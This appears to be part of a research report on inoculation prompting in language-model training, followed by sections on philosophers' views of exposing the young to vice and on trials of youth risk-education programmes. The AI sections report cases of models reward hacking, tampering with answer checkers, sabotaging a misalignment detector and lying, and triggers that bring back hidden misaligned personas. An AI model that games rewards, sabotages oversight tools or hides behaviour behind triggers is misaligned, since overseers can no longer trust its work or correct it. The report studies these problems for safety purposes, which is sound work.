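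Some results fit less well. Tan and colleagues tested a case in which a model picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers generated by another model that had been told to love owls. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than whether the instruction explained the numbers.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) summarises a rival explanation from Riché and Warncke (2026), that some of the benefit comes from training under any fixed prompt. If every example begins with the same sentence, a model can learn to produce the trained behaviour, good and bad, only after that sentence. Removing the sentence then weakens everything the model learned.

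There is evidence for this too. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capitals, which a perfectly selective method would not do. But unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in both of the original papers, so a fixed prompt cannot explain most of the benefit. It also cannot easily explain the results from Betley's teaching examples, whose wording varied from one request to the next. The two effects probably occur together. A developer who measures only the fall in bad behaviour cannot tell them apart, so it helps to also measure whether the model still learns the desired skill.

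### Reinforcement learning and Claude

Both original papers used fixed sets of examples, but much of the concern about cheating comes from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a coding task, for example, it can write code that exits before the tests run.

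Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that learning to cheat in this way can also produce emergent misalignment. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that deliberately built a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human ratings made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in programming. Anthropic then changed the training prompt to say that reward hacking was allowed. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite Anthropic's finding that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Strictly forbidding the cheating increased misalignment, as The Decoder's headline indicates. This fits the proposed mechanism, since a model rewarded for cheating against orders is also learning to disobey.

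Anthropic has adopted inoculation prompting for models it sells. According to its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the company uses the method in its "highest-risk settings" for reward hacking, along with tools that help researchers notice when a task rewards the wrong thing. It observed no significant rise in reward hacking over earlier models, apart from some over-eager behaviour when the model operated a computer through the screen. Because Anthropic used several measures at once, this does not show how much inoculation contributed. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic also used it as a backup measure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues recommend it for similar reasons, arguing that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs, so developers also need ways to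 limit the damage.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows the intended pattern clearly in a smaller experiment. Two Qwen models could solve arithmetic puzzles honestly or tamper with the program that checked their answers. When an instruction pointed to the loophole, the models cheated almost every time during training. The cheating almost disappeared once the researchers removed the instruction.

Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues concluding that inoculation prompting still gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues point out that the model generates its own attempts in reinforcement learning, so an instruction that permits cheating can lead it to try cheating more often. This problem does not arise when the training examples are fixed.

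### The behaviour remains available

Inoculated models can look safe on standard questions but misbehave when the prompt evokes their training. Tan and colleagues brought back broad misalignment in an inoculated model trained on insecure code by telling it that it wrote insecure code. Telling it that it wrote secure code had a similar effect.

The teaching examples have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues put the eight standard questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples had given almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers to these versions were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o the effect was slight, with a rate of 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, then, stating a good purpose during training had partly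 tied the misbehaviour to mentions of that purpose, which real teachers are likely to make.

One training set mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 unusually formatted questions whose harmless-looking answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, including a love of Wagner. After training on it, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to questions with the same formatting. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the effect in nine, and seven of the ten gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the instruction after training, the rate approached 100%. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters often made them identify as Hitler again. With a different training instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior, so the outcome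 depends heavily on wording.

Small changes to the instruction's wording also matter. Wichers and colleagues found that the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation for these surprising triggers. Prompts brought back the behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one produced by the training prompt. Similarity in internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The study found this correlation for two behaviours in Qwen models, and it does not establish that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

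Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, may narrow the range of prompts that trigger misaligned answers. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the original instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own output, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own output also stopped prompts with similar or opposite meanings from triggering misaligned answers. The same approach helped a DeepSeek model but did little for a Qwen model.

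Other remedies also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then passed the standard test, but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to format its replies like code. The risk of hidden triggers is therefore a poor reason to choose these alternatives over inoculation, and it makes sense to test any of these methods with prompts that resemble the training data.

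### Marker tokens, adapters and invented words

In 2026 researchers tried to make the trigger narrower or harder for users to reach. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses stratified inoculation prompting, which mixes the inoculated examples with clean ones under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that reject the bad behaviour. The clean examples teach the model that only the intended instruction calls for the bad behaviour. The method still uses an instruction that anyone can type.

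Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can attach to a model and remove. They trained the adapter to produce the bad behaviour, held it fixed while the model learned the main task, and then discarded it. Across nine test cases, the standard version suppressed unwanted behaviour strongly and left fewer surprising triggers than an instruction did, but it preserved less of the desired behaviour. It worked in three cases where an instruction could not produce the bad behaviour, including one that used a cipher the model did not know. The results were too uncertain to show how much better adapters are overall.

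Developers can also keep the trigger from users by making it an invented word. Africa and Holmes trained a new token to stand for the bad behaviour, used it in place of an English instruction, and removed it from the finished model. They compared this method with stratified inoculation on examples of harmful advice and unpopular tastes. When a user typed the English description of the behaviour, 12–32% of answers were misaligned after stratified inoculation, compared with at most 8% after training with the invented word. In one Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, the rate was 32% with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with the invented word.

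The invented word did not work for every behaviour. On the greatest-common-divisor task, a Qwen model told to affirm the user's answer accepted a wrong one 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% after stratified inoculation. The invented word also did worse on insulting replies. Even where it worked, an attacker with the model's parameters could search for strings that restored much of the behaviour in one model and about half of it in another. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

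#### Teaching the context in advance

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model the meaning of a new token before post-training. They used 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a special "quarantine" context. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice marked with the quarantine token. When tested without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in training, compared with 49% for a model that received neither the documents nor the token. On other subjects, the figures were 17% and 41%.

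The documents contributed to the effect, because putting the token's name in the prompt did not help without them. But plain inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice better. The result also did not carry over reliably to smaller and larger models, and related prompts could still reactivate the behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a worse result for teaching a model through invented documents, which did not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking. A belief stated in earlier training may be less effective than an instruction placed beside the bad behaviour.

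#### Marking dangerous knowledge

Most work on inoculation prompting concerns propensities, but Lee, Han and Yun (2026) applied the idea to knowledge in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They placed a marker token before hazardous sentences in biology texts and continued pretraining a model on the texts. They then trained it to answer dangerous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The table gives the share of correct answers without the marker for a 14-billion-parameter model. Refusals do not count as correct.

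| Training | Hazardous biology | General and biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, a method for removing knowledge | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Marker and refusals | 17.9% | 74.2% |

The model refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions after training on refusals alone, but only 33 with the marker method. Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the dangerous answers in training were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more dangerous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without also refusing related harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. This gives some support to the claim that a model needs dangerous knowledge to tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. However, the method assumes that a company keeps control of the model's parameters, while the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*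 was meant to withstand attackers who have them.

### How far the comparison with vaccination holds

Vaccines and McGuire's refutations prepare for a later attack, whereas inoculation prompting limits the damage from the training examples themselves. Those examples are not weakened first, and the instructions that elicit the most bad behaviour usually work best. The Decoder links the method to earlier Anthropic research in which small, controlled doses of malicious data made models more robust. That research sounds closer to vaccination, because the malicious data is part of the treatment.

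Unlike McGuire's students, who read rebuttals, the inoculated model is trained on requests for insecure code followed by the code, with no explanation of why the code is dangerous. Even Betley's teaching examples gave only a reason for the request. These examples support the idea that context changes what a model learns, but they do not test whether explaining a harm helps a model recognise or resist it.

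The method also does not reliably make a model more resistant to people who want it to misbehave. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour. One of the two also became more compliant with harmful requests in general. To correct this, they suggest adding examples of refusal, which would be a separate measure from inoculation.

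The analogy holds better for specificity, because an inoculation prompt, like McGuire's refutations, works best against the particular thing it addresses. Developers therefore need some idea of what might go wrong before training begins. Protection may also weaken with further exposure. In two tasks, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that longer training made the instruction less effective.

An actor playing a murderer may be a closer human parallel. The actor learns the part without becoming violent at home, because the play explains the behaviour. But rehearsals do not teach the actor to recognise a real murderer, and a familiar cue can prompt the actor to recite the lines again.

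## Philosophers on sheltering the young from vice

In *The Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC about an ideal city, Plato has his teacher Socrates argue that the city's future guardians should not play cowards, drunks or villains while they are young, because imitation that starts in childhood turns into habit. Socrates says the guardians should know about mad and wicked people without copying them.

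Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about how much the young should see of vice, meaning settled bad habits such as cruelty, greed or dishonesty. Aristotle and Rousseau largely agreed with Plato that the young should be sheltered from it. Milton and Locke thought that people who knew nothing of vice were weak or easy to deceive. They all argued from observation rather than measurement, but they thought carefully about how a lesson on harm affects a learner who cannot yet judge it.

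### The case for sheltering

The guardians' education begins with stories, so Plato wants the city to supervise the storytellers. Greek children heard from Homer and Hesiod about gods who mutilated their fathers, fought each other and lied. Plato thinks these stories are false, but he would keep them from children even if they were true. He argues that a child can't tell whether a story has a hidden meaning, and that the opinions people form at that age are very hard to remove. Explaining a story as an allegory therefore doesn't protect a child who can't follow the explanation.

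Plato later compares this early education to dyeing wool. Dyers prepare the wool carefully so that the colour will survive washing. In the same way, the guardians' upbringing should fix their beliefs about what to fear, so that pleasure and pain cannot wash those beliefs out.

Plato's student Aristotle, in *Politics*, was more concerned with habit and liking. He thought shameful talk soon leads to shameful actions, and wanted the young neither to hear it nor to repeat it. He would also keep them from comedies until they were old enough to drink strong wine at the public tables, when education would have "armed them". He cites the tragic actor Theodorus, who never let another actor, even a bad one, come on stage before him, because audiences grow fond of the voices they hear first. Aristotle thought we also grow fond of the people and things we meet first, so children should meet good things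 before bad ones. Researchers can test a version of this idea on language models by changing the order of the training data.

The same chapter recommends hardening children to cold by gradual exposure, but Aristotle does not suggest doing the same with vice, perhaps because children are more likely to come to enjoy vice, such as cruel jokes, than cold. He also calls his remarks cursory and promises to return to whether the young should ever have such liberty.

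Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762) describes how a tutor might bring up an imaginary boy. Rousseau called *The Republic* the finest treatise on education ever written, but he trusted lessons much less than Plato did. He thought early education should be "purely negative", protecting the heart from vice and the mind from error, and leaving virtue and truth to be taught later. He considered the years before twelve the most dangerous, because vices and errors take root before a child has the reason to remove them. He advised teachers to put off any lesson that could safely wait until tomorrow.

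Rousseau's best example is a fable by La Fontaine, in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its cheese. The moral is to beware of flatterers. Rousseau observed that children laugh at the crow and side with the fox, so they learn how useful flattery can be. This is a difficulty for recontextualisation, because children side with the fox even though the fable comes with its moral.

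Rousseau lets the tutor explain some of what Emile sees. If the boy sees a man in a rage, the tutor should say only that the poor man is ill and has a fever. Rousseau raises the objection that nobody can bring up a child on the moon or a desert island. He accepts that the difficulty may be insurmountable, but thinks a tutor should still come as close to that isolation as possible. Emile therefore grows up in the country, where Rousseau expects vice to look less attractive than it does in town.

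Allan Bloom, an American philosopher who translated *The Republic*, made a related argument. In a preface to his translation, he recalls that students before the mid-1960s were surprised to find Socrates censoring music, when science, politics and sex seemed more likely targets. The passage became more troubling once popular music had regained its power over the young. In *The Closing of the American Mind* (1987), Bloom argued that rock gave young people intense excitement too early and too easily, which spoiled their appetite for serious study. His evidence was mainly his impression of his own students, so the claim about rock is weak. But exposure could change what a learner enjoys without causing bad behaviour that a test would detect.

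### The case for exposure

John Milton published *Areopagitica* in 1644 to oppose an order by the English Parliament that books receive official approval before printing. He argued that good and evil grow up together in the world and look so alike that people know good partly through evil. Someone who cannot recognise evil therefore cannot wisely choose good. Milton could not praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue" that never confronts evil. He wrote that a person who rejects vice without knowing what it offers has only "a blank virtue, not a pure".

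Milton argues that if people must survey vice, reading is the safest way to do it. A reader can learn from a book what tempts a swindler without swindling anyone. Milton adds that bad books help a sensible reader discover errors, refute them and warn others.

Milton also objects to Plato on practical grounds. Censoring poetry might make sense in an imaginary city that controlled everything else, but people learn bad conduct in many ways besides books, so a real government would also have to license songs, dances, clothes and conversation. He compares the censor to a man who tried to pen in crows by shutting his park gate.

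John Locke's *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), a book of advice on bringing up a gentleman's son, gives a more detailed account of how sheltering fails. A young man who knows nothing of the world judges people by appearances and is easily cheated. He also finds the world quite different from what his teachers described. New companions then persuade him that his teachers' rules were only meant for children, and he throws himself into everything those rules forbade. This second danger goes beyond MiguelDev's worry about the defenceless rabbit, because once the young man finds that his teachers misdescribed the world, he distrusts their good lessons too.

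Locke's remedy is a tutor who reveals the world "by safe and insensible degrees". The tutor describes the fashionable vices, explains the tricks of people who will try to corrupt the pupil, and points out young men whom such people have ruined. An occasional small misadventure may help if it doesn't harm the pupil's innocence, health or reputation. The pupil should learn to think people neither better nor worse than they are, a skill that psychologists who study misinformation would call discernment. A good tutor therefore makes a trusting boy warier and a suspicious boy less wary.

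Locke accepts much of the standard objection that showing a young man vices teaches them to him. He says the effect depends on how the tutor does it, so the tutor must know the pupil's temperament and weaknesses. He also warns against forbidding children a vice before they have shown any sign of it, since the prohibition may give them the idea.

The philosopher of education Francis Schrag (2009) discusses a more extreme case in *Moral Education in the "Badlands"*. It comes from the memoir of Joseph Joffo, a Jewish boy who was ten in Nazi-occupied Paris in 1941. Joffo's father told his sons never to admit that they were Jewish. The boys invented a Catholic past in Algeria and kept to it through a week of questioning by the Gestapo. Schrag argues that parents in such places have a duty to teach their children to deceive enemies.

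But trusting nobody would have been dangerous too. On a train, Joffo confided in a priest, who told the German officers that the boys were with him. Schrag therefore thinks the parents' most urgent task was to teach their children to tell enemies from everyone else.

Schrag's argument goes further than Locke's, since it covers doing something normally wrong as well as recognising it. But he says that children who can turn to honest police and teachers do not need the same strategies, although they still have to learn that some people are criminals.

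### The doctor and the judge

Plato's most careful discussion of the relation between knowing a vice and having it is in the third book of *The Republic*. Glaucon suggests to Socrates that the best judges will have mixed with all kinds of people, just as the best doctors will have treated the most people, healthy and sick. Socrates replies that the two cases are different.

In Paul Shorey's translation, Socrates says that doctors will be most skilled if they have known many very sick bodies since childhood and have suffered every disease themselves. Their illnesses do not spoil their work, because they treat the body with the mind. A judge, however, "rules soul with soul", and growing up among wrongdoers and committing every kind of crime damages the soul that a judge needs in order to judge.

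Plato admits that sheltering the young has a drawback. Good people are often naive and easily deceived when young, because they have no patterns of wickedness in themselves to compare with other people's. He therefore wants a judge to be old and to have learned about injustice late, through long study of it as something foreign in other people's souls, so that the judge understands how great an evil it is without having experienced it personally.

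He then considers the alternative, a clever rogue who understands crime from having committed it. Such a person does well among other rogues, but among honest people is needlessly suspicious and cannot recognise a good character. Plato adds that rogues seem wise because they meet bad people more often than good ones. If ninety people in a hundred are dishonest, someone who distrusts all of them will be right about ninety and wrong about the ten who are honest. Critics of *Bad News* raised the same problem when they asked whether players had become better judges or only more suspicious.

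In this report's terms, Plato's judge has knowledge of vice without the propensity for it. The passage contradicts both the claim that protectors must have done wrong to recognise it and the idea that they should remain ignorant of it. It also explains why the precedent of medicine may not carry over to other occupations. Having a fever doesn't make a doctor want to spread it, but a judge who has cheated people may well develop a taste for cheating.

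Plato's conclusion is too strong in one respect. He says that a mind that has ever been evil cannot treat anything well, which would rule out a reformed swindler who now helps banks spot fraud. His argument doesn't show that such a person must remain blind to honesty. He also says little about how a naive young person becomes a shrewd old judge. On this point, Shorey's notes quote George Eliot's novel *Adam Bede*, whose narrator doubts that the higher nature simply understands the lower and thinks it has to learn "by a good deal of hard experience".

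Plato's distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because pretraining teaches a model about fraudulent letters by training it to produce them word by word. In that respect, the model is more like the young guardian who acts a villain's part than the judge who studies villains. It takes experiments to find out whether this practice also gives the model a tendency to deceive people.

### Timing, guidance and character

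On the question of what people should eventually know, the two sides are closer than their best-known lines suggest.

| Philosopher | In childhood | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Plato | Supervised stories, and no acting of bad characters | Judges study injustice in others |
| Aristotle | No indecent talk, pictures or comedy | Comedy, once education has prepared them |
| Rousseau | As few moral lessons as possible before twelve | History, to show how people behave |
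| Milton | Advice to leave dangerous books alone | Free choice of books |
| Locke | No bad examples from servants or other children | A tutor's gradual account of the world's vices |

Rousseau's plan for Emile is especially close to Plato's account of the judge. When Emile is older, he studies history so that he can look into people's hearts as a spectator and judge them without joining in. Rousseau also brings back fables at this age, because a young man has by then made mistakes of his own and can recognise himself in the crow.

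The freedom Milton defends belongs to "every mature man". He describes bad books as materials for making medicine, and accepts that "children and childish men" who lack the skill to prepare them may be urged to leave them alone. He denies only that a censor could stop them by force. In *Of Education*, his plan for a school, he expects young men to have their principles before they travel abroad at 23 or 24, "not to learn principles, but to enlarge experience".

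Milton also assumed that a good character could benefit from material that would harm a bad one. He cites Dionysius of Alexandria, a third-century bishop who worried about reading heretical books. In a vision, God told Dionysius to read anything, because he could already judge it. Milton thought a wise reader could find gold in the worst book, while a fool would remain a fool even with the best. He expected "virtuous education" to do more for good conduct than censorship could. Dobranski, in *Principle and Politics*, quotes Milton's later statement that nothing can be more effective than education in "moulding the minds of men to virtue". So *Areopagitica* gives little support for showing unexplained vice to a learner who has no judgement yet.

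On guidance, Locke is closer to Plato than to Milton, the other writer on exposure. Locke wants a tutor beside the pupil throughout, while Milton lets adult readers choose for themselves. Yet Milton's own example of tested virtue includes a guide. He praises the poet Edmund Spenser for sending the knight Guyon through the cave of Mammon, the god of riches, with his palmer, a pilgrim who guides him. Milton added the palmer by mistake, since Guyon goes through the cave without him in Spenser's poem.

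Locke and Rousseau disagree mainly about when the young should learn about the world. Locke says "the earlier the better", provided the pupil has a skilful guide, because he fears that a grown man will otherwise face the world without having been taught about it. Rousseau wants to wait as long as possible because he fears that a child will misunderstand the lesson. The right age therefore depends on how soon a learner can understand the explanation and how soon other people will start trying to deceive the learner.

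Plato gives another reason for putting good character first. He says young people grow up with beliefs about what is honourable but cannot defend them. When a clever questioner refutes them again and again, they conclude that nothing is more honourable than anything else, and may stop living by any rule. He would keep even the most promising students from philosophical debate until they are about thirty. McGuire used refutations to remedy the same weakness, whereas Plato preferred to wait until the person was steadier.

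### Whether temptation makes people better

Milton says that trial "purifies" people, which implies that meeting temptation improves them. But much of his argument supports only the weaker claim that temptation reveals what they are already like. He points out that a greedy man who loses all his treasure is still greedy, and that the strictest hermitage cannot make young people chaste if they did not arrive chaste. These examples show that removing a temptation need not cure a vice. By the same reasoning, adding a temptation might reveal a good character without changing it.

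Suppose someone offers a bribe to a hundred young officials, sixty of whom would always have refused it. The offer proves that those sixty are honest but improves nobody, although an observer who met only them might think the temptation had made them honest. The other forty have taken a bribe and may find the next one easier to accept.

Plato uses trials in this way to choose rulers. He would expose future guardians to fears and pleasures from childhood, test them more thoroughly than gold is tested in fire, and promote those who come through unspoiled. In the *Laws*, a later dialogue, he comes closer to Milton. One of his speakers argues that nobody can be perfectly temperate without having fought against pleasure, and proposes drinking parties under a sober supervisor as practice and a test. Shorey calls the proposal "half-serious".

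The best reason to think that Milton is also right about improvement is that people seem to get better at resisting some temptations with practice. He calls cloistered virtue "unexercised" because it has had none. But practice helps only if people resist successfully most of the time. Milton mentions the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius, who began reading an anonymous text to refute it and was persuaded by it. If a learned reader with a critical purpose can change sides, a less experienced one can too.

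Milton also says that removing sin would remove virtue, because both are concerned with the same things. This is more persuasive for temperance, which nobody could exercise in a world without pleasures, than for kindness, since a person who has never wanted to hurt anyone is no less kind for that. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks people who no longer have bad desires above people who feel them and overcome them. Milton's hero, who feels the attraction of vice and abstains, sounds more like the second group.

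Testing whether exposure improves people requires assigning young people at random to receive it or not, then comparing the two groups. None of these philosophers had such a comparison, but researchers have since run randomised trials of programmes that warn the young about risks.

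## Trials of warning and teaching young people about risk

Researchers in the United States have tested many programmes that warn young people about sex, drugs and crime. Some did little more than tell pupils to avoid a risk. Others taught them to refuse or to protect themselves, and a few took teenagers into prisons to meet inmates. In the best studies, researchers chose at random who took part. Several popular programmes had almost no effect, and some made matters worse.

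### Abstinence-only teaching

From 1998 the US government spent $50 million a year on abstinence education. Programmes qualified only if their sole purpose was to teach the benefits of abstaining from sex and they presented sex outside marriage as likely to cause psychological and physical harm. Such programmes either leave out contraception or mention it only to point out how often it fails (Chin, Sipe and colleagues, *The Effectiveness of Group-Based Comprehensive Risk-Reduction and Abstinence Education Interventions*, 2012).

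Congress also authorised a trial of the programmes, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversaw the trial. Trenholm and colleagues report the results in HHS's *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (2007). The final survey covered 2,057 young people, of whom 1,209 had been randomly assigned to one of four programmes and 848 to a control group. All four programmes offered more than 50 hours of teaching, and two met every school day.

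Four to six years after joining the study, when participants were about sixteen and a half on average, 49% of each group had never had sex. In both groups, those who had were 14.9 years old on average the first time. Over the previous year, 21% of each group had sex without always using a condom.

Teaching pupils only about the failures of condoms did not make them stop using condoms, which critics had feared, but it did make them trust condoms less. In the programme group, 23% said that condoms never prevent herpes and human papillomavirus, compared with 15% of the control group, and 21% said that they never prevent HIV, compared with 17%. Both beliefs are wrong, since condoms reduce the risk of all these infections. But the programme group was also more likely to say, correctly, that birth control pills never prevent HIV (73% compared with 69%). The pupils seem to have become readier to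 say that a method never works, whether or not that was true. Critics of *Bad News* suspected a similar change in its players.

The trial was a weak test of sheltering, because pupils in both groups still attended their schools' usual health lessons. In Milwaukee, those lessons covered contraception from the fifth grade. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding an abstinence message to the usual lessons, and it cannot show what happens to teenagers who never learn about contraception.

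Friends' support for abstinence predicted whether a young person would abstain. At the start, nearly all participants had friends who supported it. Four years later, the typical participant said only two of their five closest friends still did. Most programmes of this kind end before high school, the period when this support declines.

Other studies of abstinence teaching have had conflicting results. Chin and colleagues pooled 23 of them and could draw no conclusion, because the results varied with study design and length of follow-up.

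### Comprehensive sex education

Comprehensive sex education teaches ways to reduce the risks of sex, often while recommending abstinence as the safest choice. Some critics thought that the advice about condoms would undermine the advice to wait. Underhill, Operario and Montgomery (2007) examined this concern in *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries*.

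The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Preventing HIV/AIDS, Other STIs, and Teen Pregnancy* (2009) suggests the opposite. The Task Force, an independent panel of public health experts, reviewed 62 studies of group teaching for people aged 10 to 19. In the table, a relative risk of 0.75 means an outcome was a quarter less common among those who were taught. When the interval around the odds ratio includes 1, chance could explain the result.

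| Outcome | Results pooled | Estimated relative risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having sex | 57 | 0.88 | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) |
| Unprotected sex | 29 | 0.75 | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) |
| Using condoms | 48 | 1.12 | 1.45 (1.20–1.74) |
| Sexually transmitted infections | 8 | 0.69 | 0.65 (0.47–0.90) |
| Pregnancy | 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 (0.60–1.30) |

Young people who learned about safer sex were, on average, slightly less likely to have sex. But nearly all these figures come from teenagers' own reports, and those who had just spent weeks hearing about condoms may have given the answers they knew would sound best. Some studies confirmed infections in a clinic, but most of that evidence comes from high-risk teenagers recruited in clinics, so it may not apply to an ordinary classroom.

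The Task Force's own figures do not fully support Chin and colleagues' conclusion, in their longer account of the review, that this teaching reduces pregnancy and HIV. The confidence interval for pregnancy runs from a large reduction to a sizeable increase, and no study measured HIV infections.

Later trials were less encouraging. *More comprehensive sex education reduced teen births* (Mark and Wu, 2022) describes a federal programme that from 2010 paid local organisations to repeat methods that had worked elsewhere. Of 19 repeat trials, about 20% succeeded, 42% failed, and the rest had unclear results because of problems in carrying them out. The trials typically followed teenagers for only 9 to 24 months, and none counted births.

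Mark and Wu counted births from birth certificates rather than relying on teenagers' own reports. They compared changes in birth rates between counties that received the money and counties in the same state that did not. Suppose two counties each start with 40 births a year per 1,000 teenage girls, and the rate falls to 31 in the county without funding and 30 in the county with it. The estimated effect of the funding is the difference of one birth per 1,000, a reduction of about 3%. Across 55 funded counties and 2,872 others, the estimated reduction was 3.3%, with an interval from 0.3% to 6.3%.

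The effect is small, but it applies to every teenager in the county, including the many who never attended a lesson. The data do not show how many attended. One widely used programme combined weekly lessons on relationships and decisions with community service and support from adults, so information about contraception may explain only part of the effect.

#### A comparison with chatbots

Some writers on chatbot safety already cite this research. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, object to advice that only tells people to stop a risky activity, because it teaches them nothing and ignores their right to choose. They compare such advice to abstinence-only teaching, which they say, citing Mark and Wu, leads to more teenage pregnancies.

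That overstates the evidence. Mark and Wu left out counties that had received federal money for abstinence teaching, and they say only that such teaching is ineffective at reducing births. The HHS trial also found no rise in unprotected sex. The comparison does support the weaker claim that people told only to stop will probably behave much as before.

Prosser and Edwards also tested six chatbots on eight real conversations, none of which involved grooming. The chatbots reported signs of grooming in harmless exchanges, and one treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as evidence of risk. These mistakes were more common when the question mentioned grooming than when it asked only whether someone was at risk. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a warning can produce false alarms as well as vigilance.

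### DARE

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE) sent police officers into classrooms to teach children, mostly aged about 10 to 12, how to refuse drugs. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime prevention, the main course had 17 weekly lessons, which also covered the effects of drugs, self-esteem, stress and advertising. By 1994, schools in all 50 states were using DARE.

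The Justice Department described DARE as inoculation, but pupils mainly learned to recognise pressure and say no, whereas McGuire's students had read refutations.

CrimeSolutions rates the original DARE course as ineffective on the basis of two studies. One followed 1,334 pupils in Illinois. Straight after the lessons, DARE pupils were half as likely as others to have increased their smoking, but the difference soon disappeared, and after two years the groups did not differ in smoking or drinking. The other study followed 2,071 pupils in Lexington, Kentucky, for five years and found no difference between DARE pupils and the comparison group in their use of cigarettes, alcohol or marijuana. The comparison schools taught other drug lessons, so that study shows only that DARE was no better than the alternatives.

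Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, pooled 20 studies of DARE and found an average effect on drug use of 0.05 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen DARE pupil would do better than a randomly chosen pupil without the course only about 51% of the time. The effect on attitudes and social skills was 0.10 standard deviations, and it was smaller in studies with longer follow-up or stricter statistics. In another long study, Rosenbaum found no lasting effect on drug use overall. Urban and rural pupils benefited somewhat, while suburban pupils did slightly worse than those without the course.

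Marx and DeJong (1988), in *An Invitation to Project DARE*, a brochure for the Justice Department, promised accurate information, no scare tactics and exercises in which pupils practised what they had learned. Exaggerated warnings may therefore not explain the programme's poor results. Apparently, either those features are not enough, or classrooms received less of them than promised.

Pupils' opinions of the D.A.R.E. drug education course did not match its measured effects. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.®)*, a 1995 fact sheet, called the course "validated" and cited a poll in which more than 90% of graduates said it had helped them avoid drugs and alcohol. But graduates could not know what they would have done without the lessons, and most children of that age would have avoided drugs for the time being anyway. A year earlier, Ennett, Tobler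 and colleagues (1994), in *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations*, had pooled eight careful evaluations and found effect sizes for drug use between 0.00 and 0.11.

DARE replaced its middle-school course in 2009 with one called *keepin' it REAL*. CrimeSolutions judged three studies of that course inconclusive. In *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum* (2023), Hansen, Beamon and colleagues tested a version for younger children, but the pandemic disrupted the study. Only 24.3% of the 6,122 pupils who completed the first survey provided usable answers a year later, which makes any result hard to trust.

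#### Drug lessons that did better

Ennett and colleagues also found that DARE had a smaller effect than interactive programmes, in which pupils discuss situations and rehearse responses with one another. In a Cochrane review, *Universal School-Based Prevention for Illicit Drug Use* (2014), Faggiano and colleagues similarly found that lessons that gave only information improved pupils' knowledge without changing their drug use. Lessons that taught both general social skills and how to resist pressure had small benefits.

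Life Skills Training, one of the best-known courses of the second kind, teaches pupils to refuse drugs, make decisions, manage anxiety and handle social situations. It reviews the material in the following two years. In a trial in 56 schools in New York State, Gilbert Botvin and colleagues (1995) found less smoking, drinking and marijuana use six years later. The benefits were largest among pupils whose teachers had delivered most of the course. Critics point out that conscientious teachers may have had easier classes to begin with, so the results for those pupils do not come from a fair random comparison.

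### Prison visits and treatment groups

Scared Straight began in the 1970s at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey, where men serving long sentences shouted at visiting teenagers and described prison life in brutal detail. It was meant to deter the teenagers from crime by showing them where it led. A 1978 documentary made the programme famous, and other states copied it.

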